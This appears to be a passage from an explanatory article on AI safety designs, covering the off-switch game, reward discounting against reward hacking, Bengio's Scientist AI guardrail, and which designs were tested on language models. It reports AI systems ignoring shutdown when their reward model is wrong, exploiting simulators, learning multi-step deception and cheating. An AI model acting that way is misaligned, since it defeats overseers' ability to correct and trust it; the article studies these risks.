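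Their best-known result, the off-switch game, concerns premise 4. A robot can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let a person decide whether to switch it off. Suppose the robot estimates a 70% chance that the plan is worth 10 to the person and a 30% chance that it is worth −15. Carrying out the plan is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person knows what the plan is worth and always decides correctly, proposing it is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average, because the person allows the plan when it is good and stops it when it is bad. The robot therefore has a reason to leave the off switch working.

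The robot's reason to defer depends on its uncertainty and on the person's judgment. If the person decides wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 7 − 11.5e, so the robot should act without asking once e exceeds about 39%. The robot has less reason to defer as it learns more. If it becomes 99% sure that the plan is good, acting is worth 9.75, and waiting is better only if the person errs less than about 1.5% of the time.

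This is a problem only if what the robot learned is false. Suppose its model of people includes only a desire for speed and low cost, but the person also cares about privacy. Then no amount of evidence can lead the robot to the right reward, although it may become very confident in a wrong one. When the person reaches for the switch to protect their privacy, the robot treats this as a mistake. Ryan Carey, an AI safety researcher, made this objection in 2017 with examples in which a programmer's error in the possible rewards removes the robot's reason to obey a shutdown command. To avoid this, designers would have to include the true reward, or something close to it, among the possibilities from the start, which brings back much of premise 1.

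Premise 3 is a further obstacle, because the off-switch result describes an agent that already reasons this way and does not show how to train one. Such an agent would also have to ask often while it was uncertain, which would make it slower than one that just acted.

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, uses uncertainty more simply. The agent keeps several estimates of each action's value and also looks at how much its human annotators disagree. It then scores the action as

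J = μ/(1 + λ(ασ_m + βσ_h)),

where μ is the average estimate, σ_m is the disagreement among the estimates and σ_h is the disagreement among the annotators. The other letters are fixed weights, which in the main experiments reduce the denominator to 1 + σ_m + σ_h. If a trap has an estimated value of 12 and each kind of disagreement is 1, its score is 4. A goal with an estimated value of 8 and disagreements of 0.2 and 0.1 scores about 6.2, so the agent prefers the goal.

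In a grid with three traps that gave misleading rewards, this method cut visits to the traps by 93.6% compared with a standard RL agent. Singha also tested it on two simulated walking robots, where it avoided the sudden jumps in reward that suggested the other agents were exploiting the simulator.

The evidence is weak, however. The annotators were simulated, and one of them gave much noisier ratings at the traps than elsewhere, so the disagreement marked the places the agent had to avoid. In one experiment, Singha reports a gap of 3.2 between the agent's observed and true returns, but the returns given, 9.1 and −4.0, differ by 13.1.

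The method also assumes that rewards are most likely to be wrong where estimates disagree. If a photograph in front of the camera misleads every annotator into agreeing that the diamond is safe, their agreement gives the agent no sign that the reward is wrong. The method can discourage useful exploration, and Singha estimates that it makes training two to three times as expensive.

### Building a predictor instead of an agent

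All of these designs still produce a system that pursues goals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed an alternative called Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would combine a world model that generates theories to explain data with an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. Both would track their uncertainty instead of committing to one theory. The system would have no goals in the world, so it would have no reason to seize its reward or resist correction. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop it.

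One intended use of the Scientist AI is as a guardrail for agents that other people build. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm, and the action would go ahead only if that probability was below a set limit. Suppose the limit is 1%, and the Scientist AI assigns 90% probability to a theory on which the action is harmless and 10% to a theory on which it causes serious harm 30% of the time. The overall probability of harm is 3%, so the guardrail would block the action even though it is harmless according to the more probable theory.

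This approach tries to avoid premises 3 and 4 by giving the system no goal that could go wrong. It also deals with part of premise 2. If two states of the world produce the same image, an honest predictor can report uncertainty about which is true. But its designers would have to ensure that it reports what is true rather than what people would believe. ARC's reporter failed to solve this problem in the worst case.

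Critics doubt that a predictor can replace an agent. Someone who wants a system to run a company or develop a drug needs one that acts, and a competitor may be willing to build it. A good predictor is also easy to turn into an agent. A short program can query it for the action most likely to make a company profitable, carry out that action, and repeat. The predictor has no goal of its own, but the combined system searches for plans that increase profit and can cause the same problems as any agent with a faulty goal.

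Using the predictor only as a guardrail avoids building that loop, but the guardrail has to interpret the agent's plans well enough to recognise the dangerous ones. It may also block many useful actions, because its theories are most likely to conflict when a plan is unfamiliar. The 2025 paper is a research plan and does not report tests of a working Scientist AI.

### Which designs have developers tried on language models?

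The KL penalty is by far the most widely used. Cohen and colleagues name ChatGPT as the most prominent example of its use, and it clearly helped Laidlaw and colleagues' chatbot. The chi-squared version has also worked on a chatbot, but it did little better than KL and has been tested there only with a larger reward model standing in for the true reward.

MONA's designers also tested it on a language model, using two-step tasks they built to allow a particular trick. These tasks are far shorter than those of agents that work for days, but MONA is the only newer design whose language-model tests directly showed ordinary RL learning a multi-step deception and the alternative avoiding it.

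The experiments on discounting uncertain rewards used no language model. The off-switch result and the results on Cohen and colleagues' cautious imitator are theorems about idealised systems. Anthropic's instruction that permits cheating has been tested more realistically than any of these newer designs, but it did not stop the cheating.
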